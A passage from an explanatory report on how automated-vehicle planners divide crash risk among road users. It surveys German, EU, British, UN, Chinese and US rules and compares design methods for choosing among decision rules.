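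In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission went further into how risk is distributed. One of its twenty recommendations is that designers should reduce inequalities between road users, for example by making cars adapt to cyclists instead of expecting cyclists to adapt to cars. Most of the twenty concern other matters, such as privacy, data and responsibility.

In another recommendation, on dilemmas, the group doubted that regulators could specify exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. It would accept whatever the car did, provided that this followed from how the car distributes risk all the time, and that the aim was safer roads and more equality between types of road user. The Munich planner fits this description well because it uses the same formula for routine driving and emergencies.

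### What the European Union requires in an emergency

The European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems applies to manufacturers seeking approval for fully automated vehicles. In a critical situation, the car must try to avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise the risks to its occupants and other road users. As in Germany, it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. It also may not put the lives of its occupants above those of people outside, and it should take the vulnerability of road users into account.

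The provision on occupants rules out strict occupant priority and, it seems, the selfish half of the ethical knob. It does not stop a car from putting the people outside first, so a manufacturer could offer owners a knob that runs from altruistic to impartial, with the occupant's weight x between 0 and 0.5. In the street example, no setting in that range would make the car brake in a straight line.

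The ban on personal characteristics is hard to apply. A responsibility discount for crossing against the signal may be lawful, because crossing is an action, not a personal characteristic. But a harm model that predicts worse injuries for older people would make the car steer away from them, which could count either as forbidden weighting by age or as the attention to vulnerability that the regulation recommends. A cautious manufacturer would measure vulnerability only by type of road user, as Geisslinger and colleagues do.

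These provisions also appear under emergencies and concern risks to human life. For ordinary driving, the regulation requires a car to keep appropriate distances, follow traffic rules and give human life the highest priority. It doesn't cover how a car should divide a gap between a cyclist and another vehicle.

Enforcing the ban would be difficult too. The car must record when an emergency manoeuvre starts and ends, any collision it detects, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason for an event. It doesn't have to record the manoeuvres that the planner rejected or how the planner scored them. An investigator could therefore know that a car had swerved without knowing which rule had made it swerve.

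### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain began by setting a standard for how well a car should drive rather than rules for how it may weigh lives. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must prepare a statement of safety principles and have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would otherwise be.

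The government published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the law commissions had earlier consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and something safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but on little else, so the commissions recommended leaving the choice to ministers.

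The department proposes the careful and competent standard, which it considers higher than that of the average driver because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It rejected anything stricter because nobody had defined a stricter standard, and because going beyond the international rules would probably delay the cars and their safety benefits.

This standard works reasonably well for ordinary driving but gives little guidance in a dilemma, because software doesn't panic as a careful person might. Courts make allowances for a driver who has no time to think. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence put the reaction time that courts consider reasonable at 1.6 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 21 metres. A car whose planner reacts in 0.2 seconds travels less than 3 metres before it responds, and the planner can use the remaining distance to compare its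 options.

The ten draft principles are more specific. Self-driving vehicles should

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
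8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory where they operate.

The sixth principle comes closest to a rule for distributing risk. A vehicle should try to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". When a safety risk occurs, the vehicle should try to minimise the potential for harm.

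Suppose human drivers in a city would seriously injure 100 car occupants and 100 cyclists a year. One driverless fleet would change these figures to 10 and 95, and another to 10 and 110. The second fleet still prevents 80 injuries overall, but it makes cyclists worse off, so the principle would probably rule it out. That depends on whether a 10 per cent rise is "disproportionate", a term the draft doesn't define. The first fleet should pass because it increases nobody's risk, even though car occupants get nearly all the benefit.

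The principle protects groups from being made worse off, but it doesn't guarantee them a fair share of the safety gains. It may also permit some priority for occupants that the EU regulation forbids. If a car is much safer than a human driver for everyone, it can favour its passengers quite heavily without raising any group's risk above today's level.

The British draft covers more in another way. Respondents to the call for evidence worried that perception systems might fail to recognise children, wheelchair users or people with darker skin. A car that missed children more often than adults would put them in more danger even if its cost function contained no term for age. It is doubtful whether the EU's ban on weighting would apply to such a car, since nobody had assigned a weight to age. A principle about the risk to each group would apply whatever caused the difference.

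The department's draft doesn't rank the ten principles, which leaves conflicts between them unresolved. For example, on a road where everyone drives above the limit, following the law and minimising risk might require different speeds.

### What the government left out

In 2025 the department had asked whether to add other principles on driving without human monitoring, resistance to cyberattacks, and explainability (whether people can find out why a car acted as it did). It left out all three because it regards the first as implicit in the statement and believes other parts of the regulatory system can deal better with the other two. For similar reasons, it also left out passengers' safety and wellbeing, software updates, cooperation with investigations, and the sharing of lessons from incidents.

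In its summary of the responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department reports that 61 per cent of those who answered agreed with its approach to the three matters and 26 per cent disagreed. Some of those who disagreed argued that without explainability, ethical oversight would be weaker and fairness harder to ensure. They have a point, because although the sixth principle covers how risk is divided between groups, an outsider who suspects that a car gives cyclists too little weight would need some account of its decisions, or years of injury data, to check.

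Support for fairness was much stronger, with 85 per cent of the 59 respondents who answered wanting a principle of equality and fairness. The department responded with the sixth and seventh principles, although neither uses the word "fairness". The call for evidence drew only 80 responses. Of these, 65 came from organisations, none of them a disability group, even though the seventh principle specifically mentions disabled people.

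The government also decided against a numerical target, such as a percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early British deployments will be too small to show whether a car has met one, police records are unreliable in some areas, and collision figures become available only after a vehicle has been authorised. These are good reasons not to make a target a condition of authorisation, but they don't rule out using one in the annual reviews of fleet performance that the Act requires.

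### What 84 people told the government

The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops before it published the draft. Its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes how 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk questioned an expert, sorted scenarios and discussed what would convince them that a car was safe. Drivers and non-drivers met separately.

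Nearly all participants saw setting the standard as the government's job, and none suggested that companies should set it or assess their own work. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose injury and collision data from real roads.

Support for the "careful and competent" standard depended on explanation. The share of participants who considered it a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9 per cent before the workshops to 72.6 per cent afterwards. Participants became more supportive once they saw from a graph that the standard meant better than average. They still disagreed about how much better. One suggested that half of all drivers qualify, while others wanted the top 5 per cent.

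The researchers recommend criteria that match the very best drivers, while the department describes the standard only as higher than average. Participants may therefore have endorsed a stricter standard than the government has proposed, which weakens any claim that the public has agreed to the government's proposal.

Non-drivers had a lower opinion of human driving than drivers did. Most drivers thought that the majority of people on the road were careful and competent, but nobody in the Leicester group of non-drivers did. Consulting only likely buyers would have missed this, although the workshops were too small to show how common the view is.

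Drivers in Leicester said that an automated vehicle would have to "manage moral decisions", but none of the research questions was about how it should make them. The workshops covered how safe a car must be and how its maker should prove that it is safe enough. Their findings support government authority over the safety standard, but provide almost no evidence about which people the public would want a car to put at risk.

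A survey by DG Cities, one of the organisations behind the workshops, found similar views on the level of safety. Its *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 36.8 per cent of respondents would use a car as safe as a competent and careful driver, and about three in four would use one that was much safer. These figures help predict sales, but people's willingness to ride in such cars doesn't establish that pedestrians consent to encountering them.

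### Since the consultation closed

The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The next day the transport-technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which supports the draft as a sensible foundation. The government does not appear to have published its response yet. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect, and the department expects the wider regulatory framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

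Parliament's vote will give the principles more democratic legitimacy than any company's settings have. The vote will also settle the matter for all of Great Britain. The Department for Transport's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* describes the matter as reserved, meaning that the UK government decides for Scotland and Wales too.

City authorities also want a say. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) devotes a chapter to who decides whether driverless passenger services may operate in the capital. It then covers criteria for consent, including road danger, accessibility and dealings with the emergency services. Local consent could give people some influence over which services operate on their city's streets, but approving or refusing a whole service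 is an imprecise way to change how its cars treat cyclists.

### The United Nations, China and the United States

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted a regulation on automated driving. UN News (2026) reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and road trials. UN News expected the regulation to enter into force within about a month, whereas Britain's transport department expected early 2027. The later date fits better with the treaty procedure, which gives governments time to object before a regulation enters into force.

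The forum's experts also drafted a parallel global technical regulation under a second treaty, to which the United States belongs. The draft's main provisions on collisions, as quoted by the law firm Sidley, are that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The draft sets no quantitative performance requirements.

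The ban on causing collisions resembles the duty-based rules. It counts against swerving towards the motorcyclist, and perhaps against hitting the barrier. The provision on severity is less helpful in the street example, because it favours the barrier if severity means the worst possible injury, but a swerve to the left if it means expected harm. The provision may not apply, because a swerve to the left would probably avoid a collision, and the quoted wording doesn't specify how likely a crash must be before it counts as unavoidable.

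Regulators will have to rely heavily on each manufacturer's reasoning. In the forum records reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the rules depend more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is the manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. A manufacturer could use it to explain how its planner distributes risk, and the approval authority could then challenge that explanation. Guidance on interpreting the rules could encourage this, but it was still in draft in September, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the vote as expected in March.

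China published its mandatory national standard on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it covers vehicles at automation levels 3 and 4, and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over. If that person fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a safer state, and must be able to change lanes to do so. This requirement applies when the system reaches its limits, not when a pedestrian steps out. China's representative told the UN forum that the national rules were based on the global draft but added more detailed provisions, so the draft's wording on collisions may well apply in China too.

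The United States has moved more cautiously. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the federal road-safety regulator, invited comments on the global draft in January, asking about technical merit, compatibility with American standards, effects on innovation, and data. None of these headings mentions who should bear the risk. Once a text is adopted, treaty members are expected to start bringing all or part of it into national law, but a country that decides it cannot do so need only explain why in writing. State traffic codes, on which D'Amato and colleagues base their principles, therefore remain the main source of duties for a car on an American street.

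### What a carmaker may still choose

The table shows how each regime applies to the decision rules. The British entries are based on the June draft, and the UN entries are based on the draft global regulation and the reported terms of the adopted version.

| Regime | Forbids | Requires | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics code, 2017 (advisory) | Preferences by age or gender; sacrificing uninvolved people | Human life before property and animals | Minimising the number of injuries; sharing small risks |
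| German Act, 2021 | Weighing lives by personal characteristics | Avoiding and reducing harm, with human life first | Total harm, fair shares or maximin; duties to uninvolved people; responsibility discounts |
| EU regulation, 2022 | Weighing lives by personal characteristics; putting occupants' lives first | Obeying traffic rules; minimising risk in emergencies | Whether to minimise the total or the worst case; responsibility discounts; altruistic owner settings |
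| British draft, 2026 | Disproportionate increases in any group's risk | Obeying traffic law and the Highway Code; particular care around people most at risk | Who bears the risk in a single emergency; some occupant priority |
| UN rules, 2026 | Driving that causes a collision | Obeying traffic rules; making unavoidable collisions less severe | Whose injuries count, and how to add them up |
| China, from 2027 | Probably as in the UN draft | A move to a safer state if the user fails to take over at level 3 | Probably as in the UN draft |
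| United States, federal notice of 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | Every rule, within state traffic law |

No regime prescribes a complete decision rule, and none mentions hedging across moral theories. A team in Europe could hedge, but it would have to leave some theories out. If it gave any credence, even 0.05, to a theory that favours the young, age would affect the car's choice whenever the other theories were close to a tie, which the law forbids. A system trained on human choices could learn the same preference without anyone intending it, so its maker would have to test for it before claiming to comply.

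## How designers compare rules and select one

Several decision rules remain after a carmaker eliminates those the law forbids, and design teams use various methods to narrow them down.

### Running the candidates through the same traffic

The most direct way to compare rules is to keep the traffic the same and change only the rule. Tolksdorf and colleagues did this with their three risk settings. The software also recorded the two kinds of risk that the planner was not minimising, so they could judge each setting on all three.

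Designers can then vary the weights to see when the decision changes. The table shows the street example with one person's weight halved at a time.

| Weights | Brake straight | Swerve left | Swerve right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.156 | 0.100 | 0.120 | Left |
| Pedestrian halved | 0.081 | 0.095 | 0.120 | Brake |
| Motorcyclist halved | 0.156 | 0.060 | 0.120 | Left |
| Occupant halved | 0.153 | 0.095 | 0.060 | Right |

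Halving the motorcyclist's weight doesn't change the outcome, so a team needn't settle whether to do it. Disagreements about the other two weights do affect the outcome. Across every possible division of weight among the three people, the left swerve wins in 37 per cent of cases, the barrier in 36 per cent and braking in 26 per cent. These figures show that the left swerve's win at equal weights is not robust. They aren't probabilities that each manoeuvre is right, since nobody has a reason to think all the divisions are equally justified.

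A team that only varies the weights in a weighted sum can also miss some options altogether. Suppose three manoeuvres expose two people to risks of 0 and 0.10, 0.10 and 0, or 0.06 each. With equal weights, the weighted risk is 0.06 for the even split and 0.05 for the other two. Shifting the weights lowers the weighted risk of one of the uneven options further, so no weighting ever picks the even split, even though many people would call it the fairest of the three.

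### Discarding options that are worse for everyone

Engineers say that one manoeuvre "dominates" another if it is at least as good for every person and better for at least one. A manoeuvre that no other dominates is Pareto optimal. Discarding dominated manoeuvres is the least controversial step because it requires no view about whose risk matters more.

Wu and Lyu (2026) build a planner around this idea in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*. In their initial example, a car must yield to an ambulance, keep clear of obstacles and never cross a double yellow line, but the road is too narrow to do all three. An ordinary planner finds no permissible manoeuvre and freezes. Their planner first divides the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable, and calculates the smallest total relaxation of the negotiable rules that would let the car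 move.

Several manoeuvres may need the same total relaxation, so the planner also scores the risk to each surrounding road user, with an extra factor for how vulnerable that person is. To find the unbeaten options, it minimises one person's risk while holding everyone else's below a cap, then repeats this with different caps. Using caps instead of weights lets it find options like the even split. This produces a list of candidate manoeuvres and the risk each poses to each person, but does not choose among them.

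In the street example, nothing drops off the list.

- Braking is best for the occupant, at 0.006, but worst for the pedestrian.
- The left swerve is far better for the pedestrian than braking and far better for the occupant than the barrier, but it is the only option that endangers the motorcyclist.
- The barrier puts neither the pedestrian nor the motorcyclist at risk, and is much the worst for the occupant.

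For any two of these manoeuvres, each is better than the other for somebody, so a moral choice remains. If the planner had also considered braking half a second later, with a risk of 0.270 to the pedestrian and 0.009 to the occupant, the team would discard that option, because braking at once is better for both and no worse for the motorcyclist. Discarding such options early also helps a team that gives weight to several moral theories, since leaving them in can stretch the scale used to compare the theories.

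The outcome depends on whose risk the designer counts. Wu and Lyu define their risk scores for surrounding road users, and add other objectives such as progress or comfort as the situation requires. If a designer forgot to add the occupant, hitting the barrier would rank above both alternatives, because it carries no risk for the pedestrian or the motorcyclist. That ranking would be right for an empty taxi, but a bad mistake if a passenger were on board.

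The first stage also involves moral choices. It adds up relaxations of different rules, so being 0.3 metres too close to a cyclist could count the same as driving 0.3 metres per second too fast. On the strictest setting, the planner considers only manoeuvres that need the smallest total relaxation. This would exclude a manoeuvre from the comparison even if it were safer for everybody and relaxed the rules only slightly more.

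Elimination rules out fewer options as more people are involved. If each person were equally likely to do better under either of two options, one option would be better for everyone about a quarter of the time with three people present, but only about once in 500 with ten. Elimination is more useful for ruling out bad driving. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined how automated vehicles in real traffic balanced safety, efficiency and interaction with others, and found that only a small fraction of the recorded moments came close to the best balance. Interaction had the most room for improvement.

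### Comparing settings instead of single manoeuvres

A designer chooses one setting for thousands of scenes, and the comparison can come out differently across all of them than in a single scene. Suppose the street example has a mirror image in which a motorcyclist falls in the car's lane and a pedestrian is crossing lawfully to the left, with their risks swapped. The table shows the totals across both scenes for a car that always brakes and one that always swerves left.

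| | Pedestrians | Motorcyclists | Occupants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.012 |
| Always swerve left | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.020 |

Swerving is now better than braking for pedestrians as a group and for motorcyclists as a group, although in each scene it endangered someone whom braking would have spared. Always braking is not eliminated, but only because it exposes occupants to 0.008 less risk. A defender of duties will object to comparing groups, because the pedestrian struck in the second scene gains nothing from the safety of the one in the first. The team therefore has to settle the moral question of whether to compare groups or individuals before it discards any settings.

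This standard rules out neither the collective planner nor the egoistic planner that Tolksdorf and colleagues tested, because the collective one lowered other people's risk but raised the car's own.

The same kind of comparison can help explain a choice after it is made. Wongpiromsarn proves that if another trajectory does better than the planner's optimal choice on some rule, then one of three things holds: the advantage arises only in circumstances with zero probability, the chosen trajectory was already within the risk threshold for that rule, or the chosen trajectory does better on another rule of no lower priority. An engineer asked after a crash why the car did not swerve can look up which of these applied, although this explains the choice only under the car's rulebook and doesn't justify the rulebook itself.

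### Starting from the people affected

Value-sensitive design works in the opposite direction. The team lists who will be affected, asks what matters to them, looks for conflicts, and turns the results into engineering requirements. It then builds a version, tests it, and repeats the process.

In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues at Stanford (2018) applied a modified form of value sensitive design to a pedestrian crossing hidden from the car's view. They reasoned that human drivers balance safety, legality and mobility, and that the public would probably judge an autonomous vehicle by similar values. Their planner continually updates its estimate of the chance that someone is crossing and sets the car's acceleration accordingly. They tested it on a real vehicle on a closed course.

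*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) shows how hard it is to turn values into numbers. A simulated car gains 100 points for reaching the end of its path, loses 50 for failing to yield, and loses 5 for exceeding 6 metres per second when it cannot see anyone crossing. The car was too timid, even though the reward for finishing was twice the penalty for failing to yield. With a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle, it crept forward at about 2 metres per second until it was too close to the parked vehicle to steer round it. A simpler rule, which slowed the car in proportion to how much of the scene was hidden, sped up again too soon and narrowly missed the pedestrian.

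Nobody could have predicted either result from the points alone, which is a good reason for the repeated testing that value-sensitive design requires. It is also a reason to doubt that anyone can audit a planner just by reading its weights.

*A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) describes another version of the crossing planner, which adds up terms for legality, safety, efficiency and smoothness. The efficiency term rewards speed only when no pedestrian is in the crossing, so it never conflicts directly with the duty to stop for one. Deciding when a value applies, as the designers did here, is often easier than deciding how much weight to give it.

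Millar, Paz and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles*, tried a packaged form of the method on 16 people from the car industry, most of them engineers. The participants considered a car 100 feet from a crossing, on a road with a 25 mph limit, and a pedestrian at the kerb who had a 20 per cent chance of stepping out. They had California's crossing law, stopping distances and injury curves to consult. Small groups listed at least 20 stakeholders, chose three to five, wrote down their goals and values, and completed the sentence "[value 1] conflicts with [value 2] because …". They then tried to resolve a conflict by removing it, as a footbridge would, finding a compromise that partly satisfied both values, or sacrificing one value for the other.

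Much of the apparent conflict between the pedestrian's safety and the passenger's time comes from assuming that the car must decide at once, and calculating the stopping distance can sometimes resolve it. At 25 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the pedestrian, it can watch them for about 1.3 seconds before it has to decide whether to brake.

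The participants liked the exercise, and several wanted to use parts of it at work. But they complained that they had "no logical process to narrow down the stakeholders" and worried about their own biases. Millar and colleagues reply that practice in making uncomfortable decisions is useful. That is fair, but such practice doesn't tell anyone whom to leave out. The study also relied on what participants said in a group interview afterwards, and did not test whether the groups designed better crossings than engineers unfamiliar with the method.

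In the street example, a team using value-sensitive design would make sure that someone represented the motorcyclist's interests, and might also ask why the car was going so fast past a crossing. The method has no procedure for choosing between the motorcyclist and the pedestrian once both are in danger. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024), a dissertation by one of the designers of the Munich planner, still describes turning high-level values into working software as an unresolved problem.

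### Testing for common sense

Driving examiners assume that a person who can park and obey signals also has the common sense to handle situations the test leaves out, such as knowing not to drive through a funeral procession. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, argue that we probably shouldn't assume this of software, and that testing whether it knows the rules of the road should include testing its common sense. They want tests that reveal how a driver sets priorities, as trolley cases do, but without the unrealistic premises.

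*Driverless dilemmas*, from Inside Autonomous Vehicles, describes the desired behaviour as safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. A test for such behaviour might put a ball, but no child, on the road between two parked cars. A sensible driver slows down because a child may follow. Similar tests could cover other everyday conflicts, such as the crossing with limited visibility in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), where slowing down protects a possible pedestrian but holds up traffic.

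The main advantage of these tests is that an examiner can run them on any car, including one whose network has no readable weights. They also catch failures that people comparing moral rules assume won't happen. But they work best where nearly everyone agrees on the right answer, and people disagree about the street example. An examiner could fail a car for accelerating, or for swerving without checking the next lane. To fail it for choosing the barrier over braking, the examiner would need their own moral rule, because the word "reasonable" doesn't specify which choice is right.

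### Setting the acceptable risk first

Safety engineers often ask whether each design is safe enough instead of ranking designs. They judge this by a risk-acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of serious injuries per million miles. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024), written partly by engineers at the suppliers Bosch and ZF, points out that EU law leaves the manufacturer to define the criterion.

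ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, gives designers little help. It classifies each dangerous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could control it. This classification determines which safety measures engineers must take, but the standard doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable afterwards. That worked tolerably well when a human driver could overrule the system and so provided an informal benchmark, but a driverless car has no such driver.

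Salem and colleagues propose making the reasoning explicit. Engineers would identify each dangerous event, estimate its probability and severity, choose a measure to reduce the risk, and assess the measure's effect against a stated criterion. They could then show that a planner meets the criterion, but the proposal doesn't cover how to set it, because that involves "negotiations on a societal level".

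Even when a limit on total injuries is well chosen, a setting can meet it while putting most of the harm on one group. Hölzer makes the general point that a system with fewer crashes overall may still have moved danger from occupants to people outside the vehicle. Suppose the criterion allows ten serious injuries per 100 million miles. One setting injures four occupants and four cyclists, and another injures one occupant and eight cyclists. Both meet the limit, but a second limit of five injuries for each group would rule out the second setting. Adding limits by group is probably the simplest way to bring fairness into a process that engineers already follow, but designers must still choose among the settings that pass.

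### Adjusting theory, opinion and rights to one another

The methods described so far need moral input from outside. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, two of the Munich planner's critics, offer a way to produce it in their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025). Hölzer's review of the book, *Enter Technico*, describes the method in some detail.

Paulo and Kirchmair's method builds on Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. The philosophers Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane had adapted this for public policy, using survey data for the judgements and serious moral theories for the principles. They first "launder" the survey data by removing answers that reflect bias or a badly designed question. The better a policy matches both the remaining public preferences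 and the theories, the more support it has. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker.

Surveys disagree about whether cars should favour the young. Moral theories disagree too, because a utilitarian may count the years of life at stake, while a Kantian refuses to distinguish between people by personal features. Human rights law generally forbids age discrimination, so the car should ignore age.

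The tie-breaker helps much less in the street example. Minimising total harm favours the left swerve, while the duty not to involve the motorcyclist favours braking. Surveys give some support both to stopping in lane and to saving more people. All three people have the same right to life, so that right does not settle the choice. Hölzer likewise observes that human rights may rule out some policies without identifying a single correct one, and that the book does not specify how to balance theory against opinion. Reflective equilibrium is attractive because theory and opinion can correct each other, and simply adding up support from each source would lose that benefit.

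Designers also need to be careful with the data. Paulo and Kirchmair treat the preference for saving the larger group as perhaps their most important finding. They report that when participants in one of Bigman and Gray's studies could choose equal treatment instead, 81.6 per cent still preferred to save the larger group and 17.9 per cent chose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary material and believes that the book reversed the two figures.

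If so, the book loses an important piece of evidence, but people may still hold the preference. Moral Machine users who could signal indifference with a slider still strongly favoured saving more people. The word "equal" is also ambiguous, as argued in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), co-written by Kirchmair and Bigman. Someone who wants five people and one person treated equally might mean that the car should toss a coin, or that each of the six should count the same, which favours the five.

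Hölzer mainly objects that the method neglects what engineers can build. Current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and they sometimes miscount the people in front of them. A policy against considering age therefore forbids something the car could hardly do anyway. Children are also harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and Hölzer wants policymakers to decide how much of this unequal treatment is acceptable.

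The book also defends trolley cases by setting probabilities aside, then lists "probabilities matter" among its demands for regulation. Hölzer is right that the book needs to resolve this tension. But answering the objection requires better inputs rather than a different method. Researchers could ask the public about risks that a planner can estimate, as Geisslinger's survey did, and engineers could rule out unworkable policies before anyone compares the rest.

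### What developers say about their own practice

*All things equal* provides some of the best evidence on what people in the industry think. It reports interviews with 46 experts, 33 of whom had direct experience of developing autonomous vehicles and three of whom worked for regulators. The interviewers described two crashes. In the first, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls in front of a car, and the car must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed the details to see whether the experts' opinions changed.

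Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives. Ten stressed the rules of the road. Ten stressed responsibility, often arguing that people who choose to travel by car should bear the risks. Five thought that a victim's character or value to society mattered, and three insisted on protecting the occupant. Thirteen kept the same opinion in both cases no matter how the details changed, and eight changed their opinion in both.

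Some reasons were practical. One participant preferred steering towards a single person because a group's movements are harder to predict. This technical argument for saving the greater number would fail if prediction improved. The experts who cared about character, however, wanted the car to use information that it cannot detect and that German and EU law would forbid it to use.

The researchers classed six participants' answers as evasive. One of these participants said that the car has more than two options and should decide by distributing risk according to several principles. The Munich planner works in much this way, though the answer may still have avoided the question.

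These are personal opinions and don't establish what the experts' employers do. Because the follow-up questions differed between interviews, the study also can't show which consideration experts rank highest. One participant had heard from several companies that the people inside the vehicle must survive above all, but this is weak, secondhand evidence. A second paper, *'That's just weird'* (2025), found that experts also hold complicated views on whether cars should make life-and-death decisions at all, with some in favour.

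Companies have published Mobileye's safe-distance formulas, nuTonomy's rulebooks and Waymo's crash data, but none of these documents shows how a driverless taxi now in service weighs a cyclist's risk against its passenger's. They contain no weights, no thresholds for giving up one person's safety margin for another's, and no record of the settings that the company considered and rejected.

Some companies may have no such figures to disclose. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) says that today's systems are typically optimised for safety and efficiency and are not designed to explicitly account for conflicts between values. Academic researchers publish their planners' formulas, but *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) notes complaints that it is unclear how designers chose the principles in these planners or how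 the planners resolve conflicts between those principles.

Millar and colleagues recount that in 2016 the American regulator NHTSA invited companies to explain in a voluntary letter how they had met fifteen requirements, one of which concerned conflicts among values. Some manufacturers and engineering bodies supported this requirement in principle but replied that no engineering method existed for meeting it. The agency dropped it a year later, although some state transport departments and consumer groups wanted it back.

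That excuse is weaker now, because a company could run its planner through an agreed set of scenes and publish what the car did, the estimated risk to each person, and how much the estimates would have to change for the car to act differently. For the street example, this would take a few lines and reveal almost nothing about the code. A fully learned system could also take part, with an outside model supplying the risk estimates. Companies might tune their cars to the published scenes, so an examiner would have to keep some scenes secret.
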